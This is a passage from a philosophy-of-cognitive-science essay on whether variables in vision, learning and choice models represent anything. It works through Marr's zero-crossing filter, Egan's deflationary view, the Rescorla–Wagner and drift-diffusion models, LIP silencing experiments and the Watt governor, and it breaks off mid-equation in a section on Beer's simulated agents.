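The next step is to find where the smoothed brightness changes fastest. As brightness rises across an outline, the slope increases up to the steepest point and then decreases. The second derivative, which measures how the slope is changing, is therefore positive before the steepest point and negative after it. The point where it passes through zero is called a zero-crossing. For a two-dimensional image, Marr and Hildreth use the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions,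 which treats all orientations alike.

We can imitate both steps on a row of eight brightness values. To smooth the row, we add half of each value to a quarter of each neighbour. To approximate the second derivative, we add the smoothed values on either side of a position and subtract twice the smoothed value at that position. We assume the row continues unchanged beyond both ends.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
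|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Smoothed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second derivative | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

At position 4, for example, the last row is 20 + 50 − 2 × 30 = 10. The sign changes between positions 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. If the brightness rose only to 40, the zero-crossing would be in the same place, but the values on either side of it would be 5 and −5, so a steeper crossing means a stronger change in brightness.

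The two steps can also be combined into a single filter with the weights ¼, 0, −½, 0 and ¼. Applied at position 4 of the original row, it again gives 5 − 10 + 15 = 10. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Egan (1992) quotes Marr as accepting that the two-dimensional version of such a filter adequately describes what the retina does, at least from an information-processing point of view.

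The row doesn't show why the brightness jumps. Marr and Hildreth list several possible causes in the world: a change in lighting, such as a shadow, or a change in a surface's distance, its orientation or how much light it reflects. Each is usually confined to one place, so zero-crossings that coincide at several levels of smoothing probably have a single cause. Marr and Hildreth use these coincidences to build a fuller description of the image.

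### Shadows and cracks

In 1986 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that what such visual states represent depends on the perceiver's surroundings. In his example, small shadows normally cause a certain visual state, E, in one person. On the rare occasions when a crack causes E, she mistakes the crack for a shadow. In a second world, the optics are different, there are no such shadows, and cracks normally cause E. A person there could be physically identical to the first, and the same patterns of light could have reached her retina throughout her life. Burge concluded that E represents a shadow in the first person and a crack in the second.

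Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, sets out the argument in seven steps, which come down to four premises:

1. Marr's theory gives visual states contents about the world.
2. The normal causes of a state in the perceiver's environment determine its content.
3. Those causes could differ while everything inside the perceiver stayed physically the same.
4. The theory sorts visual states into types by their content.

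If all four are true, two physically identical people can be in different types of visual state. That contradicts individualism, the view that a person's psychological state depends only on their internal physical state.

The main reason for the second premise is that Marr wanted to explain why vision succeeds. Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, paraphrases Burge as arguing that if the two people's states had the same content, one of them would be wrong most of the time. E could hardly mean "shadow" in a world where it nearly always responds to cracks and the perceiver gets around without trouble.

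Gabriel Segal rejected that premise in 1989. He thinks E has the same content in both worlds, one broad enough to cover shadows and cracks. Neither person is then regularly wrong, so we can explain their success without assigning them different contents. Segal also holds that what one stage of vision represents depends heavily on what the next stage uses. The later stages use E in the same way in both people, so they provide no reason to say that it means "shadow" in one and "crack" in the other. The drawback is that we can no longer say the first person misperceives the occasional crack, and any mistake she makes is in what she goes on to believe.

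It is unclear how broad this content would have to be. Egan objects that it must include every possible normal cause in every possible environment, which makes it "wildly disjunctive". She doubts that it could contribute anything to later processing that a property of the image could not. Segal might prefer a simpler content, such as "thin dark mark", but that is close to a description of the image.

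Burge's later theory of perception suggests another objection. Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, explains that on this theory a perceptual state gets its content partly from the encounters with the environment that shaped the visual system. Altschul argues that the theory therefore excludes contents widened just to make errors impossible. In the shadow world, cracks played no part in making E useful, so E's content should not include them. This objection will not persuade Segal, since it relies on the second premise, which he denies.

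Real visual systems do partly separate shadows from changes in a surface. Altschul lists some of the cues, including a blurred edge and a brightness ratio of more than 10 to 1, both of which suggest a shadow. The jump in the row above is only 3 to 1, which either a shadow or a change in the surface could produce, so the second cue doesn't settle its cause. A spotlight with an unusually sharp edge can make a lit patch of pavement look like a patch of a different colour. It is natural to call this a misrepresentation, but the sorting that goes wrong happens after the filter has run, and a zero-crossing is the same whether a shadow or a stripe of paint produced it. If the visual system represents shadows as such, it probably does so in later states.

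*Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, by Francescotti (1991), questions whether Marr's own practice supports Burge. Marr used facts about the environment to work out what visual states represent, but it doesn't follow that those facts are part of what makes a state the type it is. A psychologist who thought that mental states are brain states would still want to know in which surroundings vision works, and would report that it fails in the dark.

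### The theory and the gloss

Egan rejects the first premise, so she needs neither Burge's two contents nor Segal's broad one. Suppose someone moves from the shadow world to the crack world and stays there. If Burge is right, a different theory of vision eventually becomes true of that person. Egan finds this implausible, because the same cells still compute the same function in the same way. Only our description of that function in terms of shadows or cracks would need to change.

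Egan argues that this description was never part of the theory. Marr called some elements of early vision "edges" and "bars", but Egan points out that he warned against taking individual elements to stand for things like object boundaries. The labels help readers follow the mathematics. Egan compares them with James Clerk Maxwell's use of liquid flowing through tubes to explain lines of electromagnetic force, which did not commit anyone to believing that the lines contained liquid.

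Morton replies that Marr's mathematics cannot explain vision without an interpretation. Marr divided the explanation of a system into three levels: the function it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. At the first level, he wanted to show that computing the function is enough to extract the information vision needs. According to Morton, showing this requires interpreting the visual states in terms of their normal causes, because a function over uninterpreted numbers is not about surfaces or light.

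Francescotti describes Marr's example of a cash register. The register adds because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods, and because buying something and returning it should cost nothing. In *Marr on computational-level theories*, Shagrir (2010) argues that explaining why a system computes what it does is an essential part of Marr's first level. For vision, this means showing that relations among the cells are similar to mathematical relations in the environment.

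Egan now has a good answer to this, though her position has changed. In 1992 she held that explaining how an organism functions in its environment requires adding further assumptions to the computational theory. In the précis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she includes facts about the normal environment in the theory itself, as what she calls its ecological component. The theory's other components are the mathematical function, the algorithm, the structures the algorithm operates on, and an account of how neurons realise all this.

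One of her examples shows how the ecological component works. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points are enough to determine the points' arrangement in space, if they belong to a rigid object and don't all lie in one plane. A visual system that relies on this will usually recover the right shapes, because most things around us are rigid. In a world where things changed shape as they moved, it would go through the same steps and get the shapes wrong. To explain the difference, we have to mention how rigid things are, but we don't have to say that any state represents rigidity or shape. So Morton and Shagrir are right that the "why" requires facts about the world, but those facts need not be contents.

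Contents belong to what Egan calls an intentional gloss, an informal description that links the theory to the ability it explains. We begin by asking how people see where things are, but the theory describes rates of change and correlations. Saying that a structure represents an edge shows how the theory bears on that question. The gloss also lets us count the system's performance as accurate when the structure has its normal cause and as mistaken when it has another. The choice of content is constrained, because the states must track whatever we say they represent. Egan accepts that we couldn't justify interpreting a visual system as representing share prices unless its states tracked the market.

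Egan took a weaker position in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999). She was answering Christopher Peacocke, who argued that a theory without contents could explain only contentless states, and so could never explain how we see. Egan replied that a visual system would compute the same function in any environment, but that computing it would amount to seeing only in some environments. To explain how it amounts to seeing in ours, she said, we need to interpret the system's states as representing things like depth. She now holds that correlations with depth are enough to explain the system's success, and that the interpretation makes the explanation easier to grasp.

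### Mathematical content and the shared filter

Egan does allow one kind of content in the theory itself, which she calls mathematical content. A system's inputs represent the arguments of the function it computes, and its outputs represent the values. In the row above, the inputs represent the 20s and 60s, and the outputs represent numbers such as 10 and −10. Another of Egan's examples is reaching, which involves subtracting vectors. If a cup is 30 centimetres to the right of the body's midline and 40 in front, and the hand is 10 to the right and 25 in front, the hand must move 20 to the right and 15 forward. Two internal states represent the positions, considered just as vectors, and a third represents their difference.

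Mathematical content stays the same when the surroundings change. Suppose we feed the filter a row of loudness values, one for each moment, instead of brightness values. It does the same calculation, but the zero-crossing now marks the moment when a sound gets louder. Egan adapts an example from Martin Davies in which a component of one creature's visual system is physically identical to a component of another's auditory system. Swapping the two would not change either creature's behavior. Egan counts them as the same computational mechanism, although we would interpret one as representing surfaces and the other sounds. She concludes that a state's content about the world is not essential to it.

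Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that this begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether the visual and auditory states are of the same kind. An aneroid barometer, which measures air pressure, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. A pilot cares which it is, even if a repairer may not.

Orlandi adds that a state could have had a different meaning in another system and still have a genuine meaning in this one. That seems right. A woman might never have had children, but if she has had them, she is a mother, whatever anyone wants to explain about her. The shared filter shows that its computations do not determine what its states represent in the world, but something else about the creature might.

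Orlandi also doubts that mathematical content is really content. Egan compares a computational description with measurement. When we say that a coin has a mass of seven grams, we use the number seven to describe the coin, but the coin does not represent seven. Why should the filter's output represent 10, rather than being a state that we describe with the number 10? Egan comes close to agreeing, since she sees little point in asking whether neural structures really represent specific vectors. But if mathematical content is only a way of describing causes, her theory has no content in it at all, and she would need some other reason to call the filter's states representational vehicles but not the coin's mass.

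### Does failing to find one content show that there is none?

Egan's best-known argument for making content depend on our purposes is that the facts are compatible with several candidate contents, as with the frog. She thinks that whether the visual system represents edges or abrupt changes in the light depends on what we want to explain. She adds that a state with no determinate accuracy condition cannot be wrong, so a theory that leaves content undetermined cannot explain error either.

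Orlandi, like William Ramsey, finds this unpersuasive. Our failure to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Some interpretations are better than others because of how the mechanism works, which system it is part of, and that system's environment.

A state can be clearly wrong in some cases without having one exact content. Suppose that a random burst of activity in the retina produces a zero-crossing while the eye is facing a blank, evenly lit wall. The state is wrong whether we take it to represent the edge of an object or an abrupt change in the light, because neither is present. If a sharp shadow produces the zero-crossing instead, the state is wrong only if we take it to represent an edge, because the light does change abruptly.

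Egan and Orlandi are therefore closer than they first seem. Egan agrees that the facts rule out share prices as the content, and Orlandi agrees that they may not single out one candidate. They disagree about whether the remaining candidates already amount to a content that belongs to the state. Egan's stronger argument is that we can explain even the clear case without any content. The zero-crossing occurred without its normal cause, and later stages processed it as usual. If that explanation is complete, it doesn't matter how many contents would have fitted.

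Treating the visual system as computing this function predicts its behaviour very well. Realists, Orlandi reports, explain this by saying that the system really does compute with states that have content. For the filter, however, a simpler explanation is that the connections between the cells add and subtract signals in the right proportions. Realists have a stronger case with beliefs. As Orlandi observes, someone who believes that it is raining reliably behaves in ways that suit rain, and nobody has a formula that explains why.

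### Finding the vehicles

Egan is a realist about vehicles. She thinks the structures a brain computes with are real, even though their contents about the world are our gloss. Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists cannot find vehicles without assigning them contents. An experimenter looks for neural activity that correlates with some variable, such as the appearance of a cue or the direction of a movement. She provisionally takes the activity to represent that variable, proposes a computation, and revises the vehicle, the content and the computation as results come in. She may first identify the vehicle as a single cell and later as a whole population of cells.

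Suppose a cell fires four times in a tenth of a second on each of two trials, at 10, 20, 30 and 90 milliseconds on the first and at 10, 50, 60 and 90 milliseconds on the second. The cell was in the same state both times if the vehicle is the number of spikes, but in two different states if the vehicle is their timing. To decide between these, an experimenter would usually check whether the number or the timing correlates better with what the animal saw or did. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too central to this work to lie outside the theory. They suspect that Egan puts it there to avoid explaining what meaning is.

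A commenter on Egan's précis raised a similar worry, asking how anyone could choose the relevant correlations without having already interpreted the states. Egan answered that a scientist starts with an ability that needs explaining, looks for properties of the environment that correlate with its successful exercise, and tests hypotheses about which of them the internal states track, none of which presupposes an interpretation. She added that how the scientist later interprets a state such as the frog's may depend on the question being asked, and that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic.

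The commenter thought this conceded the point. If our purposes help determine what is relevant, they affect which mechanisms we pick out, and even the phrase "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation. Egan agreed that scientists describe the abilities they want to explain in terms of content, but denied that the explanation must therefore mention content too. She is right, since a chemist can explain why a wine tastes sour with an explanation that mentions acids but no tastes.

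That reply does not fully answer Mace and Roskies, who are concerned with how scientists identify the parts of the mechanism. Egan has long held that contents can serve as temporary labels for states that scientists can't yet describe formally. Mace and Roskies grant that a finished theory might not need the labels, but think an account of neuroscience should cover how neuroscientists actually work. Egan can't dismiss this point, because she herself requires an account of content to fit scientific practice.

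She could say that much of this practice involves only correlation. An experimenter who finds that a cell's firing rate varies with the direction of a movement has learned something that belongs in the ecological component, whether or not the experimenter also says that the cell represents the direction. The choice between counting spikes and timing them is also partly a causal question. If the cells downstream respond differently to the two trials, the timing of the spikes matters, and an experimenter can discover this without deciding what either pattern means.

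Causes may not always single out one set of vehicles. The cells downstream may respond to both number and timing, and different cells may respond to different things. If several ways of grouping the same activity predict behaviour equally well, a scientist will have to choose between them for convenience. Vehicles would then depend on her purposes as much as contents do. Mace and Roskies expect Egan's position to give way to either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and contents. The position looks stable enough for Marr's filter, because we know the formula and have a good idea which cells carry it out. Neuroscientists don't yet have either for most of the brain.

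## What do the variables of psychological models represent?

The models psychologists fit to behaviour often have a formula, as Marr's filter does, but no known place in the brain. A good fit doesn't show which variables represent something, so we have to ask about each one separately. Two of the most widely used models, one of learning and one of choice, contain some variables that can clearly be read as representing something and others that can't.

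### Associative strength

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their model of learning in 1972. It describes how an animal comes to expect an outcome, such as food, after a cue, such as a tone. Each cue has an associative strength, V, which changes on every trial where the cue is present:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here α depends on how noticeable the cue is and β on the outcome, and together they set the speed of learning. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is 0 when there is no outcome. ΣV, the total strength of all the cues present, serves as the animal's prediction, so the bracketed term, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error.

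Suppose αβ is 0.1, λ is 1 for a full portion of food, and the tone is the only cue. After *n* rewarded trials, V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Very different histories can leave V at nearly the same value.

| Training | V |
|---|---|
| Seven trials, all with a full portion | 0.52 |
| Hundreds of trials, a random half of them with a full portion | fluctuates around 0.5 |
| Hundreds of trials, all with half a portion (λ = 0.5) | 0.5 |

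The psychologist Gallistel (2008) argues in *Learning and Memory* that associative strengths cannot encode anything, because each one mixes together several facts about an experience. Experiments suggest that the strength of an association, V, depends on the delay before the food, how tasty the food is, how many trials there have been and how far apart they were. A symbol must allow a later process to recover some fact about the experience that produced it, and no process can recover any one of these facts from V.

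Gallistel still thinks that brains contain representations. His favourite contrasting example, from *Learning and Representation* (2017), is dead reckoning. A desert ant looking for food keeps a running total of its displacements, which gives its position relative to the nest, and uses it to set a course for home. The total must not decay over time, or an ant that sat still would represent itself as drifting homewards. Gallistel thinks that much animal learning depends on stored facts of this kind, and that associative theories therefore misdescribe memory.

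But the ant's total is also many-to-one, since countless routes to the same spot leave the same total. The total is still useful because those routes share an endpoint, and the ant needs to know where it is. So the test for V should be whether the histories that produce one value share something in the world that matters to the animal.

Gallistel also argues that the brain could not read associative strengths even if they did encode something. If an associative strength is the strength of a connection between neurons, the receiving neuron gets only that strength multiplied by the incoming signal. A product of 6 could then come from a strength of 2 and a signal of 3, or from a strength of 3 and a signal of 2. This is less of a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner model, where the signal is 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent, so the product equals the strength whenever the cue is present.

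### Expected reward and contingency

Two of the histories in the table bring the same average reward, half a portion per trial. With a single cue and a stable supply of food, V settles around that average, so there is a good case that it represents expected reward. An animal that had to tell a gamble from a guaranteed half portion would need another variable.

With more than one cue, the sum ΣV plays this role, and the strength of a single cue can stand for something else. Suppose the training box is a background cue that is always present, and call the tone C and the food O. On trials without the tone, V for the box stops changing on average when it equals P(O | not C). On trials with the tone, the strengths stop changing when the box and tone together equal P(O | C). Subtracting one from the other gives

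V(tone) = P(O | C) − P(O | not C).

Psychologists call this difference the contingency between tone and food. If food follows 80 per cent of trials with the tone and 30 per cent of trials without it, the associative strength of the box settles at 0.3 and that of the tone at 0.5. Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, interprets this difference causally. If the tone never makes food less likely, and no hidden factor causes both tone and food, the difference is the probability that the tone is both necessary and sufficient for the food.

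The result holds only if the tone and the constant background are the only cues, the probabilities stay fixed, and learning is slow enough for chance runs to average out. Learning must also be equally fast on trials with and without food, whereas Rescorla and Wagner sometimes assumed that it is slower on trials without food. If learning were half as fast on those trials, the tone's associative strength would settle at about 0.43.

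A cue's strength can depend heavily on the order of events. Suppose the tone has already reached a strength of 1 when a light starts to accompany it. The prediction error is 0, so the light gains no strength, although food follows it every time. Psychologists call this blocking and have found it in many animals. If the two cues had appeared together from the start and been equally noticeable, each would have ended at 0.5 (ignoring the box). The light's present relation to the tone and the food is the same in both cases, so its strength cannot represent that relation.

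What a strength represents also depends on how the system uses it. *Equilibria of Perceptrons for Simple Contingency Problems* proves that a simple neural network trained on a contingency problem settles into a quite different equilibrium from the Rescorla–Wagner model. If the network turns its total into a probability with an S-shaped logistic function, for example, the tone's weight in the 80 and 30 per cent case settles at 2.23, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds of food with the tone (4 to 1) to the odds without it (3 to 7). The Rescorla–Wagner model makes the same predictions about food here, but its strength for the tone is a difference between probabilities.

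### Before learning settles

After seven trials, V is 0.52, even though food has followed every tone. If V represents expected reward, it is too low by almost half. Someone who reads V this way can accept the error, since an estimate can be wrong while it improves. But the error has a different cause from the one in Opportunity's position estimate at Purgatory, which was wrong because the wheels slipped. V is too low because it started at 0 and has had only seven trials to rise.

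We could instead take V to summarise the past. If *r*₁ is the reward on the latest trial, *r*₂ the reward on the one before, and so on, then with a single cue that started at 0,

V = 0.1(*r*₁ + 0.9*r*₂ + 0.81*r*₃ + …).

This is exact on every trial, but only because it restates the learning rule. It also makes the order of trials matter. Five rewarded trials followed by five unrewarded ones leave V at 0.24, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.41, though half the trials brought food in both cases. Giving more weight to recent trials is sensible if the supply of food changes, but how much more depends on how quickly it changes, and the model doesn't require αβ to match that rate. Expected reward is therefore a good interpretation of V once V has settled in a stable environment. Before then, the rule and the record of trials explain the animal's behaviour, and the interpretation adds little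 except that the animal hasn't finished learning.

### Trials, time and dopamine

The model also assumes that experience comes in trials. In *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, Gallistel (2025) discusses a 1968 experiment in which Rescorla gave rats shocks at random moments, on average 0.26 times a minute. To apply their model, Rescorla and Wagner divided the sessions into imaginary two-minute trials and assumed a shock on 40 per cent of the trials in which shocks were possible. With one-second trials, the figure would have been about 0.4 per cent, and as the trials get shorter, every associative strength shrinks towards 0. The value of V therefore depends partly on the trial length the modeller chooses, which had no effect on the rats.

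Gershman shows how to remove this dependence. He derives a continuous-time rule that closely resembles Rescorla and Wagner's but estimates how many rewards per minute each cue contributes. The animal then responds if the rate with the cue present is sufficiently higher than the background rate. Gallistel reports that how often animals check for food is proportional to how often it arrives, across a very wide range, which fits the idea that animals learn rates. He now uses the word "association" for a statistical fact about when events occur, and holds that the brain represents this fact. In *The physical basis of memory* (2021) he had used it for a link inside the brain, and objected that we can't infer anything about the world from such a link. For example, if we know only that a brain links two people's initials, we can't tell whether they were once married or own a car wash together.

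Neural evidence is stronger for the prediction error than for V. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that the cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at about the time it was due. In later recordings, the response to a cue grew with both the probability and the amount of juice it predicted, as a signal based on expected reward should. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed in 2013 that the signal affects learning. They stimulated rats' dopamine neurons just as a fully predicted reward arrived, and the rats learned about a redundant cue, which blocking would normally have prevented.

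Computing a prediction error requires a prediction, so these findings suggest that something in the brain represents expected reward. They do not show which cells store it or whether each cue has its own strength. They also do not support every detail of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which treats a trial as a single moment and so cannot explain when the cells fire within it. The rule also assumes that learning builds up trial by trial, but *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes newer evidence that how much an animal learns in a given period depends on the time between rewards, not on the number of repetitions.

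### The accumulator as a log-likelihood ratio

The drift-diffusion model describes quick choices between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. An internal total, the accumulator, starts between two thresholds and moves up or down as noisy evidence comes in. Its average speed is the drift rate. The person answers "right" if the accumulator reaches the upper threshold and "left" if it reaches the lower one. The reaction time is the time the accumulator takes to reach a threshold plus a non-decision time for seeing the dots and making the response.

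Suppose that each moment supplies one number, *x*, from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean is μ if the dots are moving right and −μ if they are moving left. We can measure how strongly one sample favours "right" by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that sample is in the two cases. The formula for the bell curve gives

log [p(*x* | right) / p(*x* | left)] = [(*x* + μ)² − (*x* − μ)²] / 2σ² = 2μ*x* / σ².

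When the samples are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add. After *n* samples the total log-likelihood ratio is

L = (2μ / σ²)(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ).

The running total of the samples is therefore proportional to L. If the two directions were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the dots are moving right is 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the constant of proportionality is 1, so L equals the total. Samples of 0.9, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.5 add up to 2.2, which makes the probability of rightward motion 90 per cent.

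On this account, the accumulator represents how strongly the evidence so far favours one direction. The representation can be wrong, since a brain might treat the evidence as stronger than it is. *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* (Shadlen and Gold, 2004) describes neural activity that seems to build up a "weight of evidence" of this kind.

The reading fails when the constant 2μ/σ² changes but the system's use of the total does not. If fainter motion lowers μ to 0.1, a total of 2.2 gives an L of only 0.44 and a probability of 61 per cent. When an experimenter mixes easy and hard trials and the participant can't tell them apart, the same total corresponds to different odds depending on how long it took to build up. The reading also fails if the samples are correlated. For example, counting each one twice would double the total without adding any evidence. It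 fails too if the total leaks, as the ant's must not, because early samples then count for less than late ones even when they are equally informative.

### Thresholds, delays and starting points

The threshold is part of a person's policy for turning evidence into action. Suppose an experimenter asks someone to take more care, and their threshold rises from 2.2 to 4.6 while the dots stay the same. With μ and σ as in the first example, they will now be right about 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, but they will take longer. A threshold can be a poor choice if the task rewards speed more than accuracy, but no fact about the dots would make 4.6 correct and 2.2 incorrect.

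The threshold may carry information about the cost of time, because a sensible threshold depends on that cost. An observer could then work out the cost from the threshold, just as they could work out something about the weather from a person's coat. But the decision process only compares the total with the threshold and does not use the threshold as an estimate of anything.

The non-decision time is even less like a representation. A value of 0.3 seconds is the time a person's eyes, nerves and muscles take, much as the slip variable in the engineers' tables describes how a rover's wheels behave. A brain that planned around its own delays might have a state that represented them, but the model doesn't require one.

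Other parameters are harder to classify. If the dots move right on 80 per cent of trials, the best starting point is log 4 (about 1.39) towards "right", and the starting point can then represent how likely rightward motion is. But a person might also start there out of habit or because "right" earns a bigger reward. The drift rate is also ambiguous because it rises both when the motion gets clearer and when the person pays closer attention. Fitting the model to choices and reaction times gives a value for each parameter but does not by itself identify what produced that value.

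### Silencing parietal and motion areas

Neuroscientists have looked for the accumulator in monkeys' brains. *Functional dissection of signal and noise in MT and LIP during decision-making* (Yates, Park and colleagues, 2017) summarises a popular view, in which the visual area MT represents the motion at each instant and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) represents the accumulated evidence. The evidence for LIP's role was mostly correlational, and the brain does not always use a signal that it could use.

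*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested both areas in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey watched 19 small striped patches for about a second. Some drifted in the same direction while the rest flickered. The monkey then reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets.

The recordings fitted the popular view. Firing in LIP gradually rose or fell during a trial, more steeply when the motion was stronger. The team also used repeats of an identical stimulus to calculate each cell's choice probability, which is the chance that the cell fires more on a random trial ending in one choice than on a random trial ending in the other. A value of 0.5 means no relation between firing and choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

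Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and checked with electrodes that the cells had stopped firing. Silencing MT in six sessions reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5 per cent. Performance recovered when the team moved the stimulus to an unaffected part of the visual field. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by only 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and did not bias the choices. LIP therefore made much less difference to the decision than MT did, despite having the stronger correlation.

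The drug did have an effect in LIP. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. To test whether the other half of the brain was compensating, the team put both targets on the affected side in six more sessions and still found no clear change. They accept that other areas working in parallel might have made LIP unnecessary. The monkeys also had to wait until the motion ended before responding, so the experiment didn't test whether LIP affects when a decision ends.

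Later studies have complicated both parts of the result. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* reports recordings from neighbouring areas and notes that a choice probability may come from feedback from elsewhere in the brain, so it need not measure a cell's contribution to the choice. In 2019 Yang Zhou and David Freedman found that silencing LIP did impair decisions when the moving stimulus itself was in the affected part of the visual field, which Katz and colleagues had not tried. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen, Michael Shadlen and colleagues reported that silencing LIP on one side biased monkeys' choices, but that the bias faded while the cells were still silent. This suggests that the brain can compensate quickly, so a null result is weaker evidence that LIP normally plays no part.

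These experiments show that finding cells whose firing looks like a model's variable is not enough to identify the variable's vehicle. Monkeys may still accumulate evidence, because the variable could have its vehicle in another area, or in several areas that can substitute for one another.

### When a reading is unavailable

A many-to-one relation rules out a representational reading only if the situations that lead to one value have nothing relevant in common. The situations that lead to one value of the ant's total do have something relevant in common, and so do those that lead to one settled value of V for a single cue. Dependence on history is a problem when the same present surroundings go with different values, as they do for the light in blocking. One can always define a content that covers the whole history, but that content, like the long sum for V above, tends to restate the rule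 that produced the value.

A policy parameter, such as a threshold, also represents nothing, but for a different reason. It determines what the agent does with its estimates. Whether a parameter is of this kind can depend on the mechanism behind it. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the learning rate is a fixed property of the animal and the stimuli. In the simplest version of Gershman's rule, it is 1/N, where N is the total time the cue has been present. An animal that learned this way would have to keep a record of N, and that record could be right or wrong about how long the cue had been present.

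## When is a description without representations enough?

In the models of learning and choice, the parameters that represent nothing appear alongside variables that probably represent something. Some researchers go further and argue that whole systems, perhaps including much of the mind, work without representations. Their main tool is dynamical systems theory, which describes how quantities change together over time. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave this movement its best-known example, the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed.

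### The Watt governor

The engine turns a flywheel, which turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. Watt's device has no such steps. Its arms obey the equation

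d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, *n* the gearing between engine and spindle, *l* the length of the arms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* the friction at the hinges. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second the pull of gravity, and the third the friction that slows any movement of the arms. Another equation, which van Gelder gave only in outline, describes how the engine's speed changes with the valve's setting, and therefore with θ.

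When the arms hold a steady raised angle, the first two terms balance, so

cos θ = *g* / (*l* *n*² ω²).

Suppose the arms are 0.5 metres long and *n* is 1. At 5 radians per second, cos θ is 9.81/12.5, or 0.785, so the angle is about 38 degrees. At 6 radians per second it is about 57 degrees. Someone who knew the formula could work out the speed from the angle if the arms had settled and the speed was above about 4.4 radians per second. At lower speeds the arms hang straight down.

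The arm angle stops matching the engine speed while the arms are moving. Suppose an engineer disconnects the valve and suddenly raises the speed from 5 to 6. The arms start at 38 degrees and rise through 45 degrees with the engine at 6. If the engineer then drops the speed back to 5, the arms pass through 45 degrees again with the engine at 5. At equilibrium, 45 degrees would correspond to a speed of about 5.3. With the valve connected, the relation between angle and speed is even looser, because the moving arms also change the speed.

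### Van Gelder and Bechtel

Van Gelder accepted that a representation stands in for something and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it, but he denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He noted that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that a correlation with speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation. He added that the two correlate only at equilibrium, because the arms lag behind the engine. His deepest objection was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relation he thought too subtle for the concept of representation to capture.

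In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms stands in for the flywheel's speed because the valve uses it that way, whether or not anyone calls it a representation. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form the valve linkage could use. Bechtel treated the angle's lag behind the speed as a slight misrepresentation, and saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something it also affects.

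Bechtel is right that neither the lag nor the mutual influence rules out representation. A car's speedometer also lags, and a driver who looks at it and brakes changes the speed it displays, but it still represents the speed. That leaves van Gelder's first point, about whether it is useful to say that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed. A driver can use the speedometer to decide whether to brake or overtake, or to answer a passenger's question. The governor's linkage does only one thing with the angle, and in normal use only the spinning spindle raises the arms. Calling the angle a representation therefore mostly repeats the mechanical explanation, as it would for a rifle's firing pin. Bechtel's interpretation would explain more if the governor combined several signs of the engine's speed or used the result in several ways.

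*In Defense of Representation* (Markman and Dietrich, 2000) suggests that the two sides disagree less than they think. Both accept mediating states, the paper's term for internal states that carry information a system uses to pursue its goals. A thermostat has such a state, and the state is wrong about the room's temperature when someone holds a match under the thermostat in a freezing room. Markman and Dietrich would rather ask what else a particular ability requires of these states, such as lasting a long time or having parts that combine. We can then agree with Bechtel that the governor's arms carry information the governor uses, and still agree with van Gelder that the arms tell us little about planning or language.

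### Beer's evolved agents

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer studies simulated agents whose tasks are a little closer to perception and thought. In *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue that models like his can show when people have wrongly assumed that a behaviour needs internal representations.

In one of Beer's tasks, an agent moves left and right along the floor while an object falls towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, rebuilt the agent from Beer's description. Seven sensors measure the distance to the object along different lines. They feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons. The activation *y* of each neuron obeys

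τᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *s*(*g*ⱼ(*y*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)) + *I*ᵢ.

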